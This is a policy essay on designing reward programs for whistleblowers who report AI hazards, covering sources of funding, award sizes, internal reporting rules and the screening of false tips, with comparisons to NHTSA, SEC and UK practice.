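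The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has made one well-known award. The National Law Review's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Issues $24 Million Whistleblower Award* (2022) identifies the recipient as Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer in South Korea who knew that some of the company's engines could seize and catch fire. He raised the problem inside the company, which rebuffed him, and he went to NHTSA in August 2016. In 2020 Hyundai and its affiliate Kia agreed to penalties of $210 million for recalling more than 1.6 million vehicles too late and giving NHTSA inaccurate information. NHTSA's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award* gave him $24.3 million, which was 30% of the $81 million the government had collected and the maximum allowed.

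There was a fine to share because the law requires carmakers to report and recall dangerous vehicles promptly. A legislature could similarly require AI developers to tell a regulator about a test result like Karim's within, for example, ten days. If his company hid the result, it would face a fine and he could claim part of it. But he would still earn nothing if the company reported the result and released the model anyway.

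To reward Karim in that case, a program would have to pay for a confirmed hazard (a danger that independent experts have verified) even if the hazard is lawful. The designer would have to define the danger without limiting it to a short list of causes. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends that whistleblower laws cover dangers to the public "independent of pathway", and a bounty could do the same. It would then cover a cyberattack whether the model carried it out itself or helped criminals to do it.

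A program could also wait to pay until a report leads to a fix, such as a delayed release or a better safeguard. That would direct the money to reports that made people safer. But the company decides whether to fix the problem, so Karim would get no award if its executives ignored him, which is when an outside report matters most. The company could also fix the problem and claim that it had already planned to.

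| What happens after Karim's report | Pay for a violation | Pay for a confirmed hazard | Pay for a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator fines the company for skipping a required test, but a new test finds no danger | Award | Nothing | Nothing |
| Experts confirm a lawful danger and the company delays the release | Nothing | Award | Award |
| Experts confirm a lawful danger and the company releases the model anyway | Nothing | Award | Nothing |
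| Company quietly fixes the model before the experts can test it | Nothing | Depends on Karim's records | Depends on the company's account |

AI bounties should pay mainly for confirmed hazards, with a supplement if a fix follows. Whistleblowers should also be able to receive a share of any fine, because skipping a required test is worth punishing even when the model turns out to be safe.

### Who judges the report, and who may be paid

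In criminal cases over ship pollution, federal law lets the sentencing court award up to half of the fine to people whose information led to the conviction. The judge who decides the award already knows the case, but a conviction is harder to obtain than the settlements NHTSA reached with Hyundai and Kia. The law also allows an award of up to half of a civil penalty, which requires no conviction.

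How prosecutors divide a fine can also limit the award. In U.S. District Court's *Chartworld Whistleblower Award* (2020), two shipping companies had agreed to pay $1.8 million, but only $900,000 was for pollution offenses. The court could award at most half of that, $450,000.

Courts and ordinary regulators are not well placed to confirm an AI hazard that breaks no law. The people who judge bounty reports would need access to the model, staff who can rerun the test, and a standard set before the report arrives. In Karim's case, the standard might be how much the model raises the success rate of inexperienced attackers on an agreed set of tasks. The judges should not work for an agency that uses the model, since that agency might prefer not to hear that the model is dangerous.

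Companies have some experience paying for reports of flaws that break no law. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organization, proposed that AI companies pay outsiders to find safety flaws in their models. The companies could hold open contests with a panel of judges, or privately invite trusted testers to examine internal systems. The proposal's estimate for a well-resourced trial was up to $500,000 and four months of staff time. The proposal offers a way to judge findings, but it does not address retaliation, because the testers would have the company's permission.

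For reports of lawbreaking, Beri and Baker propose a single whistleblower office for the AI industry. It would receive and investigate reports, and help people work out whether they have reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. They also propose that the government offer visas to foreign whistleblowers, who may know about violations outside the United States. The office should separate the staff who advise whistleblowers from those who judge claims, because an adviser who has encouraged someone to report may find it awkward to reject the claim.

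Beri and Baker knew of only one other paper devoted to AI whistleblower policy, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical. Designing an AI bounty therefore means relying mostly on general economics and on programs in other industries.

Those programs differ on whether to pay people who took part in the wrongdoing. In U.S. District Court's *Misuga Whistleblower Award* (2021), the government asked for the maximum of $750,000 for a crewman named Nestal, although he had joined in at least one illegal discharge of oily water. The Justice Department's 2024 pilot program, which pays people a share of the property criminals forfeit, excludes anyone involved in the crime, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). The ship-pollution approach seems better for AI because an engineer whose manager told her to skip a test may be the only person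 who can prove it, but an executive who gives such an order should get nothing.

A designer should also be careful about excluding people whose job is to find problems. Beri and Baker suggest that auditors may not need a bounty because they already have reasons to report wrongdoing. But an AI company's safety testers are often the first to see a dangerous result, and they have as much equity to lose as anyone else. The program could accept their reports once the company has had a fair chance to act on them.

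### Where the money comes from

Fines usually fund bounties. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, a bill to reward people who report illegal exports of AI chips, would put fines from whistleblowers' cases into a fund. Under the text in the Congressional Record (2026), a whistleblower could receive 10% to 30% of the fine collected, and the fund would also pay for investigations. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026 and sent it to the House, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

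Chip smuggling suits this design because it is already illegal and insiders can often prove it. Lawfare explains that the government is reportedly reluctant to fine exporters without evidence that they knew they were breaking the rules. Such evidence often exists only inside the company. In one case, an outside research firm found that the chipmaker TSMC appeared to have made a chip for Huawei, but by then millions of chips had reached China. The bill would let anyone claim an award, including foreigners and people who had never worked for the exporter. This is a good model for rewarding outside AI testers.

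The *Issue Brief* from IAPS, an AI policy think tank, argues that the chip program would probably pay for itself through new penalties. That may be right, since a few large fines could support a small office for years. But the bill would send most of the unspent money to the Treasury every year, keeping only enough to cover expected awards. A program that also paid for reports of lawful hazards would need a reserve, because those reports bring in no fines.

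| Source | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | Wrongdoers pay | No money before the first fine, and none from lawful hazards |
| Levy on developers | Steady, and paid by the companies that create the risk | Companies may lobby to control how the program spends it |
| Public money | Independent of the companies | Lawmakers can cut it each year |
| Philanthropy | Can start without legislation | Donors may have interests in the industry, and no power to compel a test |

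A levy seems the best source for hazard awards, and a small one would be enough. Suppose a program confirms ten hazards a year, pays $1.5 million for each and spends another $5 million on testing and staff. The $20 million total would be 0.02% of revenue for developers that together earn $100 billion. The legislature should set the rate by law so that companies cannot withhold the money after an embarrassing report.

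A foundation could test the idea sooner, but it would have to avoid buying secrets. If it paid a company's employees for confidential test results, the company might accuse it of encouraging them to break their contracts. The foundation could reduce that risk by paying only people who have already reported to a public authority and never receiving the technical details.

Fine-insured bounties, which the economist Robin Hanson developed for law enforcement in general, would use insurance instead. Anyone who proves a violation collects a bounty from the resulting fine, and everyone who could owe such a fine must hold insurance that covers it. Before training a powerful model, an AI developer would need an insurer willing to guarantee its fines. The insurer would then have a reason to inspect the developer's safety work and charge careless developers more. A small company also could not escape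 a fine by going bankrupt.

The scheme's weak point is the size of the risk, because a fine large enough to reflect a possible catastrophe might be more than any insurer could cover. Developers might treat the premium for a smaller, insurable fine as an ordinary cost. An insurer also wants to prevent violations but, once one has happened, would rather nobody proved it. The scheme depends on a fine, so someone would still have to make the hazard illegal.

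### How large the reward has to be

Suppose an employee considers only the money. She will report a danger if

*p × R > C,*

where *p* is her chance of being paid, *R* is the reward, and *C* is what she expects to lose by reporting. If she also wants to do the right thing, a smaller reward may be enough.

The company makes a similar calculation. It gains nothing by breaking a rule if

*q × S > G,*

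where *q* is the chance that someone reports the violation and the authorities punish it, *S* is the sanction, and *G* is what the company gains from the violation. A larger reward helps by raising *q*, because more employees are willing to report.

Givati (2017), in *Of Snitches and Riches*, looks for the lowest reward that deters violations. In his model, the reward should rise with the violator's gain relative to the sanction, what the whistleblower stands to lose, and the chance that a true report fails. A less serious violation may therefore require a larger reward than a more serious one, because its lower sanction deters less. Givati also thinks a young employee at a start-up may need a larger reward than a car worker close to retirement, who has less of a career left to lose.

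In an earlier article, *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (2016), Givati found that the best reward does not always rise with the personal cost or the risk of a false report. One plausible reason is that a reward large enough to cover a very high cost may attract too many false reports to be worthwhile. Beri and Baker cite the 2016 article for the claim that the reward should increase with personal cost, but that finding comes from the 2017 article. The difference matters for employees who could lose millions, because beyond some point reducing their losses may be better than raising the reward further.

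*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* describes another economic model and also concludes that severe retaliation calls for larger rewards. It proposes combining them with tougher penalties for fraudulent reports.

### A $1 million fine and a $600 million fine

California's SB 53 limits the civil penalty to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law gives whistleblowers a share of the penalty. If California paid Karim the SEC's maximum share of 30%, he would receive $300,000 from a $1 million fine. With a 10% chance of payment, his expected award would be $30,000, compared with the $595,000 in equity he expects to lose by reporting.

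Even if he were certain to be paid, $300,000 would cover only half of his expected loss. With a 10% chance of payment, he would need an award of $5.95 million to match the whole loss, and an award that size, at 30% of the fine, would require a fine of almost $20 million. California also could not copy the SEC's rules unchanged, because the SEC and NHTSA pay only when sanctions exceed $1 million, and SB 53 caps the fine for a single violation at $1 million.

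The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. It can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. European law does not give whistleblowers a share of the fine, but a 10% share would be $60 million. At the same 10% chance of payment, Karim's expected award would be $6 million, ten times his expected loss.

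| Award | Amount if paid | Chance of payment | Expected award | Compared with a $595,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of a $1 million fine | $300,000 | 10% | $30,000 | $565,000 short |
| Half of a $1 million fine, the ship-pollution maximum | $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 | $545,000 short |
| 10% of a $600 million fine | $60 million | 10% | $6 million | $5.4 million over |
| Fixed award for a confirmed hazard | $1.5 million | 40% | $600,000 | $5,000 over |

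The 40% in the last row is a guess, based on the assumption that experts who can test the model would confirm a real danger more often than a regulator could prove a violation and collect a fine. If the chance of confirmation were only 20%, the fixed award would have to be about $3 million.

The size of the fine also limits what any reward can achieve. Suppose Karim's company would gain $50 million by skipping a test and releasing its model a month early. A single $1 million fine would not deter it even if someone were certain to report the violation. With a $600 million fine, an 8.4% chance of punishment would be enough. Beri and Baker therefore recommend sanctions high enough to cancel the expected gain from breaking the law. They also warn that introducing very high sanctions and rewards all at once could make AI companies resist later rules, and suggest expanding the program gradually.

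Ship-pollution awards have been smaller. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Cases under the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships (APPs)*, a list by a law firm that represents whistleblowers, describes three crew members who split $450,000 equally after a $2 million fine. The $150,000 each received is probably several years' pay for many sailors but only a quarter of Karim's expected loss. The same amount might well persuade a contractor who tests AI models and owns no shares in the company to report a hazard.

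### When to pay

Kim Gwang-ho waited more than five years for his award. He first visited NHTSA in August 2016, it opened its investigations in May 2017, the companies paid their penalties in January 2021, and NHTSA announced his award that November. Such a long wait greatly reduces what a reward is worth to someone who has just lost their salary. If Karim would accept 10% less, compounded, for each year of delay he avoids, an expected award of $595,000 in five years is worth about $351,000 to him today.

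The settlement terms also reduced Kim's award. Of the $210 million in penalties, Hyundai and Kia could spend $56 million on safety data systems and a test laboratory instead of paying it to the government. They would owe another $73 million only if they broke the agreement. Kim also asked for 30% of the safety money, which would have raised his award to $41.1 million, but NHTSA counted only what it had collected. It promised him 30% of the safety money if the companies later had to pay it to the government.

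An AI regulator may face the same choice. It might reasonably prefer that a company spend $50 million on better safeguards rather than pay it as a fine, but a whistleblower whose award depends on the fine would then receive less. The program should therefore count required safety spending when it calculates the award, and pay the whistleblower from its own reserve.

A hazard program could also pay in stages. The chip bill would require officials to decide within 60 days whether a report was credible, but the whistleblower would receive nothing until the government had collected a fine. A hazard program could set a similar deadline for confirming the danger and then immediately pay $300,000, which Karim could use for rent and a lawyer. He would receive the rest once the experts had assessed how serious the danger was, and he would have to repay the first part only if he had lied.

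The amount should also depend on how quickly Karim reports. Under the SEC program, he can earn more by waiting until his company has misled investors. A hazard award could remove that incentive by paying the full amount for a report made within 60 days of discovering the hazard and half for a later one, unless he had a good reason to wait, such as trying to get the problem fixed internally.

NHTSA's program also shows the risk of administrative delay. Congress created it in 2015, but the agency adopted detailed rules only in December 2024, and a regulatory freeze applied to them a month later, according to Foley's *NHTSA Adopts Final Rule to Formalize its Whistleblower Program* (2025). In March 2026, Kim's $24.3 million award was still the only one listed on NHTSA's *Whistleblower Program* page. It shows that a safety program can pay generously, but an ordinary employee can't learn much from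 a single award about her own chances of receiving one.

### Floors, caps and fixed awards

Setting the reward as a percentage of the fine works badly when the largest possible fine is $1 million. A program that shares fines under SB 53 or the RAISE Act would need a minimum award that does not depend on the amount collected. But Beri and Baker would keep every reward below the sanction to prevent collusion. With a $1.5 million minimum award and a $1 million fine, a company and an employee could arrange a violation, pay the fine, collect the award and split the difference.

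A large developer is unlikely to risk its reputation for half a million dollars, but a struggling start-up might. The program could limit the floor to large developers and refuse to pay anyone who had arranged the violation. Raising the maximum fine would be better because it would both remove the opportunity to profit from arranging a violation and deter the company.

Where fines can reach hundreds of millions of dollars, the program needs a cap on awards. An award of 30% of a $600 million fine would be $180 million, about thirty times what Karim would need at a 10% chance of payment. With a $10 million cap, his expected award would still be $1 million. Very large awards may also discourage internal reporting. In the model described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting*, most employees stop reporting internally once the outside reward exceeds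 a certain amount.

The cap would be too low for some of the wealthiest employees. An employee who faced the same risks as Karim and held $20 million in equity in the same proportions would expect to lose $3.4 million. With a 10% chance of payment, she would need a $34 million award to offset that loss. It would be hard to justify paying her that much more than a colleague with the same evidence. Protecting her equity is a better solution, and the same protection would reduce the bounties needed for other employees. At a 10% chance of payment, each dollar that a contract removes from the expected loss reduces the award needed by ten dollars.

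Lawful hazards produce no fine to share, so reports of them need fixed awards. The program could publish three amounts in advance, perhaps $250,000, $1.5 million and $5 million, and have its experts choose among them based on how likely the hazard is and how much harm it could cause. The experts would still have to make a difficult forecast, but they would not have to estimate the dollar cost of a disaster that never happened.

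The award a reporter needs also depends on what their contract already protects. Karim's expected loss is $870,000, including lost pay and legal costs. With a 40% chance of payment, he would need an award of about $2.2 million to cover it. If his contract fully protected his equity, his expected loss would fall to $275,000, and an award of about $690,000 would be enough. The program could then pay him and an outside tester the same amount for the same discovery.

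## Keeping internal reporting alive and filtering weak claims

Even if its designers set the amounts well, a bounty for reporting AI hazards could draw reports away from the people inside the company who can fix a problem fastest and overwhelm the program's experts with mistaken claims.

### Why a bounty might lead staff to bypass the company

Suppose Karim finds on a Monday that the new model helps with cyberattacks. His manager could have someone rerun the test by Wednesday and, if the result holds, add a safeguard before a government office had found an expert. But if only the first person to report a hazard gets paid, Karim risks losing the payment by telling his manager, because a colleague who hears about it could report it to the office first. Debevoise (2024) raises this problem with the Justice Department's pilot program, which pays only for reports of misconduct the department doesn't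 already know about.

Rewards can also lead people to delay reporting, because an award that is a share of a fine may grow as the wrongdoing grows. According to Compliance Week, when the British government rejected rewards in 2014, one of its concerns was that problems might go unreported for longer. Delay may be especially harmful in AI because a company can't recall a model that it has let people download.

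### The SEC's 120-day rule

The SEC (2011) faced this objection when it wrote the rules for its program. Many companies wanted the SEC to pay only employees who had reported internally first. A group that included the US Chamber of Commerce and Verizon warned that employees would face "an irresistible temptation" to go to the SEC unless the rules gave them a significant incentive to use internal channels.

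The SEC chose to encourage internal reporting with incentives. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her report as if it had arrived on the day she reported internally. Suppose Karim tells his company's compliance staff on 1 March that the company is lying to investors about its model. A colleague tips off the SEC on 1 April, and the SEC opens an investigation. If Karim files by 29 June, he counts as the first whistleblower, provided his information was specific and credible enough to have started an investigation. The colleague can still win an award if her information contributed significantly to the case.

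The SEC also credits an internal reporter with what the company finds. If Karim's company investigates his report and gives the results to the SEC, he can claim an award as if he had supplied them himself, so even a vague report could earn a large award. Taking part in the company's compliance process can raise his award percentage, and obstructing it can lower it.

The SEC first proposed 90 days. Nearly everyone who commented on the length wanted more, and the law firm Paul Hastings asked for 180 on behalf of clients, according to Mondaq's *SEC enacts even more rigorous whistleblower program after public comment*. The SEC stopped at 120 because it wanted good information quickly. (The 120-day wait for compliance and audit staff is a separate rule.)

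The SEC gave several reasons for not making internal reporting compulsory. Some people would tell nobody if they had to tell their employer first. A company that learned of a report early might destroy documents or pressure witnesses. Even an anonymous report can reveal who wrote it. The commissioners adopted the rules three to two. According to a summary on JD Supra, employees still had substantial financial incentives to bypass their companies.

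The rule has three gaps that matter for AI. It preserves an employee's priority for an award but doesn't protect her job. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that Dodd-Frank's retaliation remedy covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee of a private company who reports internally has no claim under that law if the company fires her before she goes to the SEC. The SEC also pays nothing if an internal report succeeds and the company quietly fixes the problem. Finally, the 120-day window is too long when a model is due for release in a month.

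An AI whistleblower program could close the second and third gaps by letting Karim file a sealed, dated copy of his report on the day he tells his manager. The program would open it after 30 days, a week before the planned release, or whenever he asked, whichever came first. If the company fixed the hazard in time, he could still claim an award once experts had confirmed the hazard from his records. However, a company that knew about the sealed copies might send every internal report to its lawyers instead of its engineers.

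### Why a 75% figure does not settle the question

Supporters of bounties point out that most people who win SEC awards raised their concerns with their employer first. The share was 80% in fiscal year 2015, according to Mondaq, and seven of eight in the SEC's *2019 Annual Report* (2019). It was above 75% in 2021, according to JD Supra, which notes that the SEC has since stopped publishing the figure. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, sent the SEC a study in which roughly 90% of people who filed qui tam suits had first reported internally. The SEC doubted that people would behave the same way under its own program, because someone filing a qui tam suit has to submit a detailed complaint in federal court, while an SEC whistleblower only has to complete a sworn form.

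None of these figures shows what employees would have done without a bounty. Suppose 100 employees each discover a fraud. In the table, the bounty either leads ten people who would have stayed silent to report to the SEC or diverts ten who would have told their company. Everyone who goes to the SEC has the same chance of an award.

| | No bounty | Bounty brings in ten silent employees | Bounty diverts ten internal reporters |
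|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the company | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Tell the company, then the SEC | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Go straight to the SEC | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Tell nobody | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Share of SEC whistleblowers who told the company first | None to count | 75% | 75% |

The SEC would publish the same figure, 75%, in both cases, even though companies lose a sixth of their internal reports in one and none in the other. Dey and colleagues' study of qui tam suits is better evidence because it compared courts before and after rewards rose. It found no measurable fall in internal reporting.

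People also bypass their employers for reasons other than money. Half of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied reported outside their organizations first, though few of them could have won a reward. At least 83% had gone outside by the time they made their last report, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their reports. These were famous cases, so ordinary employees may be more patient, but a company that wants to hear about problems first probably gains more by acting on reports than by opposing bounties.

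### When the company can buy silence

*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, by the economists Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, examines cases where senior managers are the wrongdoers. In these cases, an employee who reports internally gives those managers a chance to buy her silence.

Suppose a report to the authorities has an 80% chance of leading to a $10 million fine, of which Karim would receive 30%. His expected reward from reporting is $2.4 million and his company's expected loss is $8 million, so both are better off if the company pays him $5 million to keep quiet. The payment could be a promotion or a new equity grant instead of cash. If Karim loses nothing by approaching the company, only a reward larger than the fine would rule out such a bargain, and a reward that large would tempt people to stage violations.

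Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should neither require employees to report internally first nor make internal reporting easier. The first conclusion is persuasive, but the second goes too far for AI, because their model leaves out honest managers who would fix a problem if they knew about it. An employee can usually judge better than a lawmaker writing a general rule whether her managers are unaware of a danger or have knowingly accepted it. This supports the SEC's decision to let employees choose whether to report internally first.

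### Rewards, penalties and false reports

The same economists also ask when a reward tempts people to lie. In their basic model, an employee knows whether her company broke the law and decides whether to report it. If the report succeeds, she receives a reward *R*. If it fails, she pays a penalty *f*. Courts make mistakes, so a false report succeeds with probability *a* and a true one fails with probability *b*. Honest people report and liars stay away when

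*a / (1 − a) ≤ f / R < (1 − b) / b.*

The table applies this to a $1.5 million award for a confirmed AI hazard, with experts in place of the court.

| False reports that experts accept | True reports that experts reject | Lowest penalty that deters a liar | Penalty at which honest people stop reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | $167,000 | $6 million |
| 30% | 40% | $643,000 | $2.25 million |

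A narrower range of penalties works when the experts are less accurate. Buccirossi and colleagues find that greater accuracy is the only change that reliably helps. Demanding stronger proof leads experts to accept fewer false reports, but also to reject more true ones.

Retaliation makes false reports harder to prevent. The program must offer a larger award to offset it, but a larger award also tempts liars with nothing to lose, and only a larger penalty will deter them. Protecting whistleblowers' equity lets the program pay smaller awards, which also reduces false reports.

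The basic model would punish honest people whose reports fail. In a fuller version, a second trial decides whether the employee lied. If experts reject 40% of true reports and the second trial wrongly convicts 5% of honest people, an honest reporter has a 2% chance of punishment. An AI program should also separate rejecting a report from deciding that the reporter lied. But the model covers only lies, and many weak claims about AI will come from people who sincerely believe them.

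### Britain's case against rewards and its partial change of policy

Britain's best-known official case against rewards is *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014), a note to Parliament from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The two financial regulators had visited American agencies and lent the SEC a member of staff to study its program.

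The regulators feared that rewards would attract opportunists passing on rumors, and that some people would entrap others and then report them. An AI tester could similarly design a test to exaggerate a danger. The regulators also expected courts to distrust witnesses who stood to gain from a conviction. This is less of a problem for AI hazards if experts can rerun the test. The public may also dislike seeing highly paid people receive millions for doing their duty, an objection that applies strongly to AI companies.

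The regulators reported that none of the American agencies had seen a significant increase in the number or quality of tips, and that only a handful of people had received awards, under a complex and costly system. Fewer than 1% of the regulators' own whistleblowing cases led to a fine, so almost all of their whistleblowers would have received nothing from a reward based on fines. The number of cases the FCA recorded had risen by 55% in 2012 and 42% in 2013 without any rewards.

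Buccirossi and colleagues reply that the regulators ignored published research, including Dyck and colleagues' results on health care fraud. Spagnolo and Nyrerod likewise argue in *Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards* that even important institutions have made claims with no empirical backing. According to FREE Policy Briefs, there are only a few known, anecdotal cases of malicious reports in the United States.

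The critics are right that the regulators claimed too much. The SEC's rules had been in force for barely two years when the regulators visited, which was too soon to conclude that rewards would not encourage whistleblowing. But the health care research does not show that financial regulators were receiving better tips, so it does not answer the regulators' narrower point. The small number of proven liars is also only partly reassuring, because agencies rarely have a reason to find out whether a useless tip was a lie or a mistake.

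The PRA held to its position in 2018, when its head, Sam Woods, replied to a rebuttal from American advocates in *Bank of England Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers Report* (Woods, 2018). He rejected the size of fines as a measure of success and pointed to rules that make a non-executive director accountable for protecting whistleblowers. AI companies could adopt such a rule with or without bounties.

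Other British agencies have since moved toward rewards. A December 2024 report by the Royal United Services Institute, a think tank, concluded that well-designed schemes increase reporting and deter crime, according to TLT's *Adopting a system of financial rewards for whistleblowers in the UK*. The Serious Fraud Office included whistleblower incentive reform in its 2025–26 business plan, according to Pinsent Masons' *Whistleblower incentives scheme part of SFO business plan*. Hogan Lovells reports that the tax authority's new program pays 15% to 30% of the tax recovered through a report if that amount is at least £1.5 million. The smallest reward would therefore be £225,000.

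Extending rewards to reports of fraud would need new legislation, and as of January 2026 the Serious Fraud Office's director, who had campaigned for them, was leaving early (Cadwalader's *SFO head to step down as speculation grows over future of agency* (2026)). Neither the tax program nor the American ones offer a model for rewarding reports of AI hazards that break no law.

### Why AI claims are harder to check

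Karim's claim is partly a forecast, and no one can confirm a forecast from records. If he says there is a 10% chance of a serious attack within a year and none happens, he may still have been right.

Experts can also disagree about what the same results mean. Many of the best-qualified people have worked for an AI company and may hold equity in one. The evidence is usually confidential, so the program can't publish a claim and invite criticism as a scientist would. It may even be unclear whether a company broke a rule. Beri and Baker give the example of an employee who has to judge whether a system is potentially high-risk before anyone has used it.

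Text generators probably make weak tips harder to filter out. A tip full of correct technical terms used to be some evidence that its author worked in the field. Now anyone can ask a chatbot for a fluent report with an invented test log, and an expert may need several days to check it. Critics cited by Beri and Baker already consider the SEC's 30 to 50 staff far too few for the tens of thousands of tips it receives each year.

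Beri and Baker answer that the number of false tips matters less than how often those tips succeed, because companies would have less reason to obey the rules if they faced fines either way. That is true, but an unsuccessful tip still takes up an expert's time, and a sound warning may sit unread behind it until after the model's release.

### Screening 1,000 tips

Suppose an AI program receives 1,000 tips in a year, of which 20 are sound. A first review passes 90% of the sound tips and 5% of the unsound ones. It therefore forwards 18 sound tips and 49 unsound ones, so 27% of the forwarded tips are sound. That share is low because unsound tips outnumber sound ones by 49 to 1 among the original tips, not because the reviewers are careless.

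If a full technical check costs $50,000, checking all 67 claims costs about $3.4 million. If chatbots raise the number of unsound tips to 5,000, the same review forwards 250 of them. Only 7% of forwarded claims are then sound, and checking all the forwarded claims costs $13.4 million.

The next table applies the measures to the original 1,000 tips, adding one at a time. It assumes that a sworn statement deters 40% of unsound tips and 5% of sound ones, that an evidence requirement removes 80% of unsound tips and 30% of sound ones, and that penalties for knowingly false tips deter 20% of unsound tips and 10% of sound ones. The technical panel sees only the 67 forwarded claims and passes 80% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. These rates are guesses, and the results are rounded.

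| Measure | Sound claims that pass | Unsound claims that pass | Share that are sound | Sound reports lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First review alone | 18 | 49 | 27% | 2 |
| Sworn statement | 17 | 29 | 37% | 3 |
| Evidence requirement | 13 | 10 | 56% | 7 |
| Penalty for knowing falsehood | 16 | 39 | 29% | 4 |
| Technical panel after the first review | 14 | 5 | 75% | 6 |

**Sworn statements** are easy to require, and the SEC already requires them. They should discourage people from sending invented tips in bulk, at least if prosecutors can reach them. But they may also frighten off a junior employee who has heard about a test result but hasn't seen it. The form should therefore let her separate what she saw from what she heard or suspects. If she wants to stay anonymous, her lawyer could keep the signed copy.

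**An evidence requirement** removes far more weak claims, but it also excludes more sound ones than any other filter. Former employees no longer have the company's files. Current employees who copy them may break their confidentiality agreements, or be identified because the company logs every download. The program could instead accept a precise description of the evidence: the name of the test, the date, the model version, who ran it and where the company keeps the results. An outsider using a chatbot to write a claim would struggle to get those details right, and a regulator with legal powers could request the files.

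**Technical panels** are best at filtering out weak claims, but they may also reject a danger that is new or that most experts consider unlikely. To reduce that risk, a claim could go forward if two of five members found it plausible. Panel members should not hold equity in the company they are judging or in a competitor.

**Penalties for knowing falsehood** do the least to filter weak claims, because most people who send unsound tips are mistaken rather than lying. They could also deter honest employees who are unsure of their evidence or who fear that a powerful company will accuse them of lying. The program should punish only proven lies, and should never treat its failure to confirm a hazard as proof that the employee lied.

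It should also demand much less evidence before it investigates than before it pays. If overlooking a sound claim causes $10 million of harm on average, spending $50,000 to check a claim is worthwhile whenever the claim has more than a 0.5% chance of being sound. Delaying a release by even a month could cost the company $50 million, so the panel should check urgent claims first and confirm the danger before anyone orders a delay.

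The company can often help with the first check. The SEC said in 2011 that in appropriate cases its staff would describe an allegation to the company and let it investigate and report back. An AI whistleblower program could do the same and might learn within a day that Karim had misconfigured his test. But if only four people had seen the result, just asking the company about it could identify him, so the program should ask only if he agrees.
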